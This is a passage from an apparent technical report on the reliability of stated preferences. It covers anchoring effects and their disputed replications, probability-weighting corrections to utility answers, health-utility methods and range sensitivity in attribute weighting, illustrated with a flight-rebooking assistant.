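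Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single figure. Suppose a student whose number ends in 25 would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. The range doesn't settle whether to buy the average wine at $25, but the student has to answer and says yes. That answer limits later ones, because the average wine must now be worth between $25 and $30, and the rare wine must be worth more than the average one. The student's later prices will look orderly, even though the first answer could just as easily have been no.

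### Coherent arbitrariness

The students might have been unsure how much they would enjoy the products, so in a second experiment Ariely and colleagues let people experience what they were pricing. They played 132 people a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. They asked one group whether they would listen again if paid 10 cents, asked another the same question with 50 cents, and asked a third group nothing. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, three times for each duration.

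The average price was 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 44 cents with no anchor and 60 cents after the 50-cent question. Prices also rose with duration, averaging 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three lengths. The ratios between a person's prices for different durations were about the same in all three groups, and the gap between the groups did not shrink over the nine rounds.

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. People adjust their prices sensibly for differences they notice, such as a longer sound or a better wine, but an irrelevant number can set the level they adjust from. A check for internal consistency won't detect the problem. The anchor affected prices in this experiment even though, after each price, the computer asked people whether they would listen for five cents less and for five cents more, and had them reconsider if their replies didn't fit the price.

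An economist who saw only that prices rose with duration could mistake this for evidence of stable preferences. Gary Becker pointed out the potential for a similar mistake in 1962, when he observed that even shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would buy less of a product when its price rose.

The order of the questions also affected prices. In a third experiment, with sounds ten times as long, half the participants priced the sounds from shortest to longest and half from longest to shortest. Both groups priced the 300-second sound second, but those who started with the shortest sound asked $5.56 for it, while those who started with the longest asked $3.65. Participants had apparently adjusted up or down from their own first answer.

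The participants in that experiment also ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. The anchor, taken from their social security numbers, had changed their prices, which averaged $3.55 for people with low numbers and $5.76 for people with high ones, but it had no detectable effect on the rankings. This suggests that the anchor changed how people translated annoyance into dollars rather than how annoying they found the sound.

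Anchors also affect choices that don't involve money. In the last experiment, people chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the sound. Those who had first considered one minute of sound would tolerate up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would tolerate up to 162 seconds. Both groups accepted more sound to avoid a larger drink. In the additive model, the anchor would change the weights between attributes but not the curve for each attribute.

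Another experiment used bound queries as its anchoring questions. Forty-four people heard three different sounds and considered an offer for each before naming a price. Half saw offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, and the other half saw them in reverse. On the first sound, 55 percent accepted 10 cents and 73 percent accepted 90 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant in so small a group. On the third sound, the figures were 41 and 82 percent. The first yes or no revealed little about what people wanted, even though the first offer had the most influence on their prices. By the third sound everyone had seen the same three offers, but people who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63.

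### A disputed replication

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, repeated the second experiment as closely as they could with 116 students in Bologna. Average prices were 20 euro cents after the low anchor, 23 with no anchor and 25 after the high one. Prices were 29 percent higher after the high anchor than after the low one, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the original experiment, the difference was 50 percent.

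Maniadis and colleagues found a gap of 0.26 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparisons between experiments with different spreads. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 0.71. They estimated the original gap at 0.94, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.38, but couldn't check this because the original data had been lost. Their own result also depended on counting any price above 100 cents as 101, as Ariely and colleagues had done. Without that adjustment, the averages for the two anchors were almost identical.

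They also used a model to explain why surprising first results call for caution. Suppose one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and a typical experiment gives a significant result for 80 percent of true hypotheses and 5 percent of false ones. Then only 64 percent of significant results reflect a real effect (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045)). If a second, independent experiment also gets a significant result, the figure rises to 97 percent.

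In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their statistics blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) argued that the Bologna experiment was too imprecise to count as a failed replication. Its data were compatible with both no effect and a percentage effect larger than the original one. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. People also round, so someone might say "five" both times even if an anchor doubled their price from three cents to six. The effect of duration was also smaller in Bologna, and the anchor's effect relative to it was similar in the two experiments.

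Simonsohn and colleagues also examined the p-values in the original paper. When researchers run many analyses and publish only the ones that work, their p-values tend to fall just under 0.05. Four of the five experiments they checked had p-values below 0.01 and the fifth was below 0.02, so selective reporting is an unlikely explanation. These objections are convincing, but they only mean that the replication shouldn't lower our confidence in the original finding. We can't tell from the Bologna data whether the effect exists or how large it is.

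### Which anchors change prices

The product experiment also had mixed results. Swedish researchers found an effect for five of six products in 2010, but Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found none for any of six products in 2012. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) tried to find out why the results differed. They varied whether the anchor came from a social security number or a numbered card, whether people were recruited from a class or by email, and whether people were told they were taking part in a class activity or an experiment. None of these changes made a detectable difference.

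Across their three experiments, with 392 people in the analysis, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the stated price by 19, 23 and 26 cents. In the third experiment, some people first recalled what they had paid for similar things, but this did not detectably reduce the anchor's effect. Pooling their data with the earlier product studies gave an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and stated price.

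Yoon and colleagues did find that an anchor has more effect when it falls among the prices people might plausibly pay. In their first experiment, $25 for the chocolates was at the 91st percentile of what people would pay and $75 at the 99th, so most anchors were far too high. For the keyboard, the same prices were at the 24th and 91st percentiles. The correlation was 0.12 for the chocolates and 0.26 for the keyboard. One theory of anchoring predicts this. It holds that people start at the anchor and adjust until they reach a price they find acceptable, so someone who would accept any price up to $20 will stop at $20 whether they start from $25 or $50.

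Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had participants set the anchor with dice so that nobody could mistake it for a hint about the item's value. Each of the 316 participants in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named the lowest price they would take. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls €5.79, a difference that was not significant. Each extra euro in the anchor raised the price by an estimated two cents, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. This interval excludes an effect as large as the 23 cents per dollar that Yoon and colleagues found, at least when people are selling wine and the anchor is set by dice.

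Ioannidis and colleagues then combined their results with those of earlier experiments that used real incentives. Anchors that seemed informative had a sizeable effect, especially on unfamiliar goods, while clearly random ones had none. They conclude that people are too ready to treat an irrelevant number as relevant. That fits their data, but they classed the anchors as clearly random in only two studies, their own and a 2012 one by Fudenberg and colleagues. They classed social security numbers as "questionable" because some participants in a 1999 study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson had considered them informative (34 percent in one experiment and 15 percent in another). The anchor had a stronger effect on these participants in only one of the two experiments, so this belief may explain only part of the anchor's effect.

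A larger review, *Anchoring in Economics* by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, counted social security numbers as random anchors and reached a less clear-cut result. It combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and price (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34). The average was 0.21 for random anchors, 0.28 for fixed anchors given without explanation, and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the item. Real financial incentives made no discernible difference. Results varied widely between studies, and later studies tended to find smaller effects. A correlation of 0.27 means that the anchor accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in prices.

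The largest review, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers judgements of every kind, including factual estimates. It collected 2,601 effects and found an average difference between high and low anchors of 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after corrections for publication bias. Li and colleagues' correlation corresponds to roughly 0.55 on that scale, so anchors seem to influence prices less than judgements in general. According to the review's preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, the effects were smaller or absent when the anchors were random numbers or used a different kind of quantity from the answer, and smaller when people knew the subject well. Studies with incentives also found smaller effects, but incentives made no difference in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that accompanied the review.

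Much of this research uses numbers that ought to be irrelevant, so it may understate the problem for an assistant. A traveller can't see why the assistant mentioned $100 and may reasonably assume it is a typical price. Suppose each extra dollar in the anchor adds 23 cents to the answer here too. A traveller who would say $75 after a question about $40 would then say about $103 after a question about $160. In this report's first example, where the threshold was $89 an hour, that difference would change the booking from flight 1 to flight 3.

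In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found no reliable way to measure how strongly a particular person responds to anchors. This makes it hard to correct each traveller's answers for anchoring, although average effects can be fairly predictable.

### Paying for one lake or for all of them

Coherent arbitrariness may also help explain scope insensitivity in environmental surveys, where the amount people say they would pay barely rises with the quantity on offer. Governments sometimes use such surveys to value public benefits that have no market price, such as cleaner water. In a 1992 study by Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, the amount people said they would pay to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario was statistically indistinguishable from the amount for all of the province's polluted lakes.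 If people said $30 in both cases and there were 100 polluted lakes, the first answer would imply a value of $30 per lake and the second a value of 30 cents.

Kahneman and Knetsch thought people were paying for the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which one lake provides about as well as a hundred. Economists who use such surveys objected that the questions described the benefits too vaguely, and pointed out that a second clean lake may be worth much less than the first to someone who only wants somewhere to swim. A small survey can also miss a real difference. Richard Carson reviewed the tests in 1997 and found that most detected higher payments for larger quantities.

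Carson's review shows that the amounts people say they would pay usually rise at least somewhat with quantity, but a statistically significant rise can still be very small. If payments rise from $30 to $36 when the number of lakes rises tenfold, the difference will be significant in a large enough survey, even though the value per lake falls by 88 percent. Whether that fall is reasonable depends on how quickly people really lose interest in additional lakes, which the survey was meant to find out.

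Moral satisfaction can't be the whole explanation, because a weaker version of the effect appears with groceries. As Ariely and colleagues recount, Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people in 1998 to price small and large quantities of things like toilet paper, applesauce and tuna. The difference between the two prices was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when separate groups priced one each. People who see both quantities can adjust the second price from the first, as the listeners did with longer sounds, but people who see only one have nothing to compare it with.

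Asking someone about both quantities may still not show how much more they value the larger one. A person who has just said $30 for one lake may raise the price for 100 lakes mainly because repeating $30 would look silly. A booking assistant may get a similarly misleading figure if it divides a traveller's single price for a faster flight by the hours saved, because the traveller may not have been thinking about the hours.

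### Constructed, discovered or noisy preferences

Researchers disagree about what these prices measure. Paul Slovic thinks people partly construct their preferences while answering, drawing on whatever the task brings to mind. Fischhoff described a range of positions in a 1991 essay that asked whether there is "anything in there". At one end, people have a ready answer to any clearly worded question about their values. At the other, they have firm views on only a few basic matters and must derive the rest. If the second view is right, a good interview has to help people think as well as record what they say.

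A constructed price need not be arbitrary. For example, a traveller who works out the value of an hour from their hourly wage could reach the same figure every time without having stored it. An anchor has more influence when the traveller has no such method, or has several that give different results.

Charles Plott, who also ran the mug experiments described earlier, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. It holds that people have coherent preferences but respond impulsively at first to an unfamiliar task. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, their decisions come to reflect what they really want. If so, an anchor would influence beginners but lose its effect as they gain experience.

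The response model in the first section implies a third view, in which people have stable preferences and report them with random error. Random error alone can't explain anchoring, since there is no reason for it to be positive for people with high social security numbers and negative for people with low ones. But someone who is unsure of their own value might treat the anchor as a hint. If their own impression is m and the anchor is a, the best way to combine the two is

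stated price = (1 − w)m + wa, where w = s²/(s² + h²)

Here s is the typical error in the person's own impression, and h is the typical error they expect in the hint. The 23 cents per dollar in the product studies corresponds to w = 0.23, which means people treat the anchor as if its typical error were about 1.8 times that of their own impression. That is far too much weight for a social security number, but the formula explains several results. When people know that the number came from dice, h is infinite and w is zero, as in Amsterdam. When the good is unfamiliar, s is larger and the anchor has more influence.

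In the experiment on three different sounds, people's final prices stayed closer to the first anchor, which the formula does not easily explain. According to the formula, someone who treats 10, 50 and 90 cents as equally good hints should end up with the same price after seeing them in any order. The result is what one would expect if people had made up a price early on and then tried to be consistent with it.

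### Evidence that would separate the three accounts

Repeating a question isn't enough to tell these accounts apart, because people who made up a price and remember it may answer even more consistently than people who report a stable preference with noise. A better test is to give two groups different anchors and follow them over time.

| Test | Constructed | Discovered | Stable with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
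| Explain that the anchor is random | Some effect may remain | Some effect may remain at first | The effect disappears |
| Let people practise without seeing others' prices | The gap between groups can persist | The gap closes | The gap closes if experience outweighs the hint |
| Ask again after people have forgotten their price | A new anchor can set a new price | Practised people return to the same price | Answers scatter around the same price |

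Each account has some support. The Amsterdam result favours stable preferences with noise, because the effect disappeared when people knew the anchor was random. The nine rounds of pricing the sound favour construction, because the gap between the groups did not close. But people with the high anchor asked for more money and so won fewer payments. They heard the sound only 2.8 times on average during those rounds, compared with 4.5 times for people with the low anchor, so they had fewer chances to find out whether they were asking too much. They also earned less, $1.53 on average against $2.16.

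Market experiments leave it unclear whether people hold a stored value. Ariely and colleagues also had small groups bid against each other for payments to hear the sound. Bids became more alike within each group, but groups with different anchors stayed apart. With a 10-cent anchor, the average bids for the three durations were 24, 38 and 67 cents, while with a $1 anchor they were 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11. In Amsterdam, people traded the wine after pricing it and then priced it again. The average distance between a person's price and their group's original average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. Discovering their own tastes should not make people all move towards their neighbours' prices. They might have been copying one another, or using other people's bids to estimate the wine's shop price.

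The rankings are the best evidence that people store something. People ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever their social security number, and a higher anchor did not lead them to rank the sound as more annoying than a missed bus. When Ariely and colleagues later offered a choice between the sound and a painful finger squeeze in a vise, 72 percent of people who had started with a low anchor chose the sound, as did 64 percent of those who had started with a high one. The difference was not significant, but with 44 people, only a large difference would have been. A reasonable reading is that people often know which of two similar things they prefer and have a rough range of acceptable prices, but no exact figure.

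In a decisive experiment, everyone would hear the sound equally often, whatever price they named, so that a high anchor didn't reduce their experience. Participants wouldn't see other people's prices, and weeks later they would get a new random number and name a price again. If the second number moved prices as much as the first had, practice would not have uncovered a stored value. If it had no effect and the two groups now asked for similar amounts, the discovered preference hypothesis would look much stronger. To test the noise account, the experimenters would have half of each group roll the dice themselves and give the other half the same numbers without an explanation. If noise were the only cause, the numbers would affect only the people who got no explanation.

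## Probabilities and importance weights as answers

Most people have some practice at naming prices. They have much less practice at stating the probability at which a gamble becomes acceptable or the weight each attribute should carry, the other two numbers that optimisation models often need from them.

### Finding the probability

In a standard gamble, a person states what chance of getting the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, would be as good as getting some other outcome for certain. Suppose the best outcome is $100, the worst is nothing, and the system needs the utility of $40. An interviewer can narrow down the answer through a series of choices. The person prefers a 90 percent chance of $100 to a certain $40, but prefers the $40 to a 50 percent chance. They choose the gamble at 75 percent and the $40 at 65 percent, and can't decide at 70 percent. The system therefore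 records 0.70 as the utility of $40.

The interviewer could instead fix the chance and ask for the amount. If a person says that $40 for certain is exactly as good as a 50 percent chance of $100, then $40 is the gamble's certain equivalent, which implies a utility of 0.50 for $40. Under expected utility, the two methods should agree.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this by asking the same people linked questions. Someone might first say that a certain $40 is as good as a 50 percent chance of $100, then later say what chance of $100 would be as good as a certain $40. The second answer should be 50 percent whatever the person's utility function, even if they misjudge chances, because the same misjudged 50 percent enters both comparisons. The four experiments covered gains and losses and both orders of questioning.

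*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) reports that probability answers led to systematically higher utilities than certain equivalents. If the person in the example answers 70 percent, $40 has a utility of 0.50 by the certain equivalent method and 0.70 by the probability method. A system offered a 60 percent chance of $100 in place of the $40 would accept it using the first figure and refuse it using the second.

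### How probability weighting and loss aversion change the answer

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, describes two habits that could distort these answers. One is probability weighting: people act as if small chances were larger than they are, and as if medium and large chances were smaller. The 1992 version represents this with the function

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

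Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. For a stated probability of 0.70, the numerator is 0.70^0.61, or 0.804. Adding 0.30^0.61, or 0.480, gives 1.284, and raising that to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.507. The weight w(0.70) is therefore 0.804/1.507, or about 0.53. A person who demands a 70 percent chance is treating it like a 53 percent chance, so the utility of $40 is 0.53 rather than 0.70.

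Weighting alone can't explain why the two methods disagree, since it affects both linked questions equally. The other habit, loss aversion, can. A person offered a certain $40 may start to think of it as theirs. The gamble then offers a gain from u to 1, where u is the utility of $40, and threatens a loss from u to 0. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the person is indifferent when

w⁺(p)(1 − u) = λ w⁻(1 − p)u, so u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ w⁻(1 − p)]

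Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 2.25 for λ and 0.69 for γ in the loss function. With these values, a stated 70 percent gives 0.534/(0.534 + 2.25 × 0.328), or 0.42.

In the certain-equivalent question, people seem to start from the worst outcome instead. Every outcome is then a gain, so only probability weighting applies. A 50 percent chance has a weight of 0.42, so the utility of $40 is also 0.42. A person with a single utility for $40 could therefore give both answers in the example, and the corrected formulas would recover 0.42 from each.

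The table applies the same typical values to other answers to a standard gamble.

| Stated chance | Utility after correcting for weighting | Utility after correcting for weighting and loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 35% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The gap between the last two columns shows how much the result depends on a guess about the person's starting point. If someone never thinks of the $40 as theirs, their answer needs only the first correction.

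### Tests of the correction

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed corrections of this kind for both methods in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods. That is impressive because they used Tversky and Kahneman's values instead of fitting values to their own data.

The 2005 study was a harder test. Sixty-five economics students in Murcia valued two health states using five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. They took practice questions home and had to explain their answers before each session. Three methods had them compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble, and the other two had them compare two gambles. *Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) had proposed comparing gambles with each other because people seem to give guaranteed outcomes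 special treatment.

Two health states, three durations and ten pairs of methods gave 60 comparisons. Under expected utility with every year of life counting equally, 44 of the 60 differences were statistically significant. Using Tversky and Kahneman's values reduced this to 33. Using values fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15, but Bleichrodt and colleagues had chosen those values to make the five methods agree as closely as possible, so this result probably makes the theory look better than it is.

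Comparing two of the methods shows what went wrong. In the standard gamble, the median answer was that 24 years in the milder health state would be as good as a 68 percent chance of full health, with death as the alternative. In one of the gamble-against-gamble methods, the median answer was that a 35 percent chance of living in that state would be as good as a 17 percent chance of full health, which implies a utility of 0.17/0.35, or 0.49. If we apply the typical values to these medians, taking death as the starting point for the second method, 0.68 falls to 0.40 and 0.49 rises to 0.70. The correction reverses the gap between the methods and widens it from 0.19 to 0.30.

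The students apparently overweighted small chances less than Tversky and Kahneman's participants had. With the values that best fitted their answers for this state and duration, a stated 70 percent would become 0.49 instead of 0.42. A designer therefore can't assume that a published correction will suit a new group, let alone one person. Comparing gambles with gambles may be a simpler remedy, because the two methods that did so gave similar results under ordinary expected utility, though they might still share an error.

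It is also unclear whether the system should correct the answer at all. The traveller in the first section should say 55 percent for flight 3, but would say about 83 percent if the typical values applied to them. Suppose a standby ticket offers a 75 percent chance of the best journey and otherwise the worst. A system that corrects the 83 percent to 55 would book the standby ticket, which the traveller would refuse if asked. The correction helps the traveller if they would refuse because they misjudge the chances, but it overrules their preference if losing a good flight they already had would make them miserable. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend the corrected figures only when talking with the person can't resolve such biases.

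### Gambles, time trade-offs and ratings in health care

Health economists use these numbers to compare treatments. They multiply the years a patient lives by the utility of their health, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), to get quality-adjusted life years. Suppose a treatment costs $150,000 and restores full health for ten years to someone whose current health has a utility of 0.70. The treatment adds three quality-adjusted life years at $50,000 each. If the correct utility is 0.42, it adds 5.8 at about $26,000 each, which could change whether a health service pays for it.

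The standard gamble is one of three common ways to find this utility. In a time trade-off, the respondent judges how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years in the patient's condition. An answer of seven years gives a utility of 7/10, or 0.70. On a rating scale, the respondent marks a point between the worst and best health.

Time trade-offs involve no chances, so probability weighting doesn't affect them, but other biases do. Loss aversion makes people reluctant to give up years, which raises the answer. If people also value distant years less than near ones, they give up more years, which makes the answer too low. Bleichrodt and colleagues estimated this second effect under prospect theory for the milder state. With their estimates, an answer of seven years out of ten would imply a utility between 0.74 and 0.79.

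Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, in *Health utility bias*, compared ratings, gambles and time trade-offs across 27 studies. They argue that a person's rating of a moderate illness can change with the severity of the other conditions on the list. These errors go in different directions in different studies, so averaging many studies should shrink them, while the errors in gambles and time trade-offs should remain.

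| Comparison | Average difference in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Rating minus time trade-off | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Rating minus standard gamble | −0.23 (−0.28 to −0.19) |
| Rating minus gamble corrected for weighting | −0.09 (−0.13 to −0.05) |
| Rating minus gamble corrected for weighting and loss aversion | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |

Unlike the fitted values from Murcia, the correction was not derived from the data it reconciled. But Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may have a consistent error of their own. If they do, the agreement could be a coincidence. They also corrected the average answer in each study because they didn't have the individual answers.

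They also assume that the methods should agree. According to a theory popular in the 1970s and 1980s, the utility that governs gambles can legitimately differ from the value people place on outcomes that are certain, because some people dislike risk itself. If so, the correction removes part of what the gamble was meant to measure. Doctor and colleagues reply that this theory can't account for the violations of expected utility that experiments keep finding.

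Similar averages across methods are little reason for a system to trust one person's answer. Balázs and Brodszky (2026), in *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, reviewed 12 studies that compared time trade-offs with other methods. Time trade-offs differed from gambles and ratings by 0.01 on average. Among 194 Thai patients with cervical cancer, the averages were also close, at 0.80 for time trade-offs and 0.81 for ratings. But the range expected to cover 95 percent of individual differences ran from −0.52 to 0.51, so two patients with the same time trade-off could have ratings half the scale apart.

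Agreement was much better in a Korean study of 46 hypothetical health states, where the correlation between gambles and time trade-offs was 0.87, on a measure that also falls when one method gives consistently higher values than the other. In a Chinese study of short-sighted patients, the correlation was 0.11, although both methods averaged 0.95. Almost all the patients gave a number close to 1, so there were few real differences for the two methods to agree on. The method may matter less for ranking very different conditions than for placing one person's condition on the scale.

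### Importance depends on a range

An assistant rebooking a cancelled trip might ask, "How important is cost, compared with delay?" Suppose the options add between $0 and $1,000 in cost and between 0 and 5 hours of delay. The traveller says the two matter equally, so the assistant gives each a weight of 0.5. The full range of cost then counts as much as the full range of delay, so 5 hours are worth $1,000 and one hour is worth $200.

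If a $2,000 option then appears and the system keeps the weights, the value of an hour doubles to $400, as it did with the $1,400 fare in the first section. An option that saves two hours for $600 was too expensive before but is now worth it. To keep an hour at $200, the cost weight would have to rise to two-thirds and the delay weight fall to one-third.

The question "How important is cost?" has no definite answer unless it specifies a difference in cost. A traveller who answers it may be thinking of the range of costs among the options on the screen, the range across all the trips they have taken, or no particular range.

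### Do people adjust their weights?

Since the 1970s, decision analysts have tested whether people's importance weights depend on the range of an attribute by changing the range and asking for the weights again. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded that people have plausible ranges in mind and are unwilling to change their weights when the list of options changes slightly. That would be sensible, but the system would need to know which range each person had in mind.

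Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured how much people adjusted their weights when an attribute's range changed, as a proportion of how much they should have. A score of 0 means that they ignored the range, and 1 means that they adjusted fully. Scores ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34, according to a review of this research by Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. People adjusted more when Von Nitzsch and Weber inferred weights from overall judgements by regression than when they asked for the weights directly. Weights that people gave for a range they found intuitive were no better than the others, which counts against the idea that everyone has a reliable range of their own in mind.

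Monat also describes six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron in 1991. The range made no difference to the weights in five of them. It made a substantial difference in the sixth, where people judged leadership and interpersonal skills on arbitrary scales that they couldn't relate to any experience. People may ignore the range for things like rent and exam marks because they already have a sense of what a large difference is, and use it only when they lack that sense.

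*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking people for attribute weights. Some people rated the importance of each attribute directly. Others used trade-offs, in which they balanced a change in one attribute against a change in another, or swing weights, described below. The last column shows the result for the cancelled trip if the index is the share of the necessary change in the weight ratio that people actually make.

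| Method | Range-sensitivity index | Value of an hour after the cost range doubles |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | $400 |
| Direct importance | 0.12 | $357 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 | $247 |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 | $245 to $225 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | $200 |

Fischer's explanation is that people pay attention to the range only if the task forces them to compare amounts across attributes. Someone can say that cost is very important without picturing a particular sum, but can't say how much delay would cancel out a $1,000 saving without thinking about both amounts.

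### Splitting an attribute into parts

The list of attributes can also change the weights. In 1988, Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported that people tend to give an attribute more total weight when the question splits it into several parts. The total should stay the same, because the parts only describe what the whole already included.

In the cancelled trip, a designer might replace delay with time spent queueing, time in the air and lateness at the destination, whose ranges add up to the same 5 hours. A traveller who had split 100 points equally between cost and delay might now give 25 points to each of the four items. The three delay items then get 75 points in total, where delay had 50. With a cost range of $1,000, the implied value of an hour rises from $200 to $600. Most people wouldn't divide the points so mechanically, but even a partial shift could change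 the booking.

Splitting delay into three parts can give it more weight merely because there are three of them. A system can check for this effect by asking how much delay matters as a whole and then, in a second question, how to divide that weight among the parts. The order of the questions matters less than preventing the extra weight. Merging attributes to shorten a questionnaire carries the opposite risk. If one interface lists "comfort" and another lists legroom, noise and food, travellers using the second may appear to care more about comfort.

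### Swing weighting

Swing weighting puts the range into the question. For the three flights in the first section, the procedure has four steps:

1. The traveller imagines a flight with the worst level of everything: $750, 10 h 15 min and two stops.
2. They say which single attribute they would most like to move to its best level. If they choose to cut the fare to $100, that swing gets 100 points.
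3. They score the other swings against it. Cutting the duration to 4 h 24 min might be worth 60 points, and removing both stops 40.
4. The system divides each score by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

If a $1,400 fare appears, the price swing grows from $650 to $1,300, so the system should ask again. With straight-line utilities, a consistent traveller would now value that swing twice as much as before, scoring it 100 and the other two 30 and 20. The new weights are 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, and an hour is still worth $67.

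Fischer's 0.62 for swing weights is a large improvement on 0.12 but still well short of full adjustment. Monat recounts an earlier study, by Stewart and Ely in 1984, that found only weak range sensitivity when people used swing weights to judge pollution control. People may agree to consider the swing and then answer from their general view of how much the attribute matters.

Monat shows how this can lead to a bad decision. A buyer compares an Accord at $16,100 with a Cavalier at $15,900. The Accord uses less fuel, performs better and looks better, but the buyer has said that price should get 70 percent of the weight. If the system stretches the $200 price difference across the whole scale, the Cavalier wins by 7 points to 3. Full adjustment would reduce the weight on price to about 18 percent, and the Accord would win easily. With an index of 0.62, Monat calculates a weight of 51 percent,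 and the Cavalier still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

Real people mostly avoided this mistake. When Monat asked 42 students and university staff for swing weights on similar cars, 41 of the resulting scores favoured the Accord. The method did worse on a choice between two televisions. The Sony cost $9 more than the Hitachi, but it needed repairs slightly less often and scored one point higher for sound, and picture quality was equal. Swing weights still ranked the Hitachi higher for 23 percent of people, which can happen if someone gives the $19 price range 40 percent of the weight and each of the three other attributes 20 percent. Monat compared the scores with what he expected a sensible buyer to want, not with purchases, so some of these people may have preferred to save $9.

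Monat's own remedy keeps simple importance weights but fixes the range. Each person names a price they would consider excellent and one they would consider terrible, and the system places the real prices between the two, so a new offer can't widen the range. This method ranked the Sony higher for everyone, and two-thirds of the people in the car experiment preferred it to swing weighting.

It has a weakness that those results don't test. In the car experiment, people's "terrible" prices ran from $22,000 to $60,000. Suppose two buyers both call $18,000 excellent and give price a weight of 0.5, but one names $22,000 as terrible and the other $60,000. A dollar then counts for more than ten times as much in the first buyer's score as in the second's. The first buyer may really be that much more careful with money, or the second may just have remembered an expensive car. Monat couldn't tell which,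 because the test cars were so close in price that almost any wide range would favour the Accord.

With either method, the system can show the traveller what the weights imply in ordinary units. Few people could say whether a cost weight of 0.5 is right for them, but a traveller who learns that their weights imply an hour is worth $400 can say they would never pay that much. The system can then ask about the trade-off directly.

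## Comparisons against ratings

Designers who distrust stated prices, probabilities and weights often ask people to compare options instead. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, call numeric ratings too demanding and say that comparisons are much easier, especially for people who must stay consistent across many options. They list 21 algorithms that question a decision-maker while searching for a good design or plan, and 12 of these can learn from pairwise comparisons. They left out algorithms that ask for numbers directly, so the list shows only that comparisons are popular among designers who have already rejected ratings.

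### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose two colleagues, Ruth and Omar, have to take the same flight, and each rates two options from 1 to 10. Ruth much prefers flight 3, and Omar slightly prefers flight 2. The table shows their ratings when both use the whole scale, and when Ruth is too polite to rate anything below 6.

| | Flight 2 | Flight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, using the whole scale | 4 | 9 |
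| Omar | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7 |
| Ruth, being polite | 7 | 8 |
| Omar | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 6.5 |

Ruth's preferences are the same in both cases, but her politeness changes the booking. A comparison avoids this problem, because she picks flight 3 however she uses the scale. But Omar picks flight 2, so the result is a tie, and the comparisons don't record that Ruth cares more.

The system can recover the strength of a preference from comparisons only by assuming something about how people make mistakes. Suppose Ruth picks flight 3 99 percent of the time and Omar picks flight 2 70 percent of the time. Under the logistic response model, Ruth's preference is 5.4 times as strong as Omar's. If the noise in their judgements follows a bell curve instead, it is 4.4 times as strong. Both figures also assume that Ruth and Omar are equally careful.

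### When comparisons give better estimates

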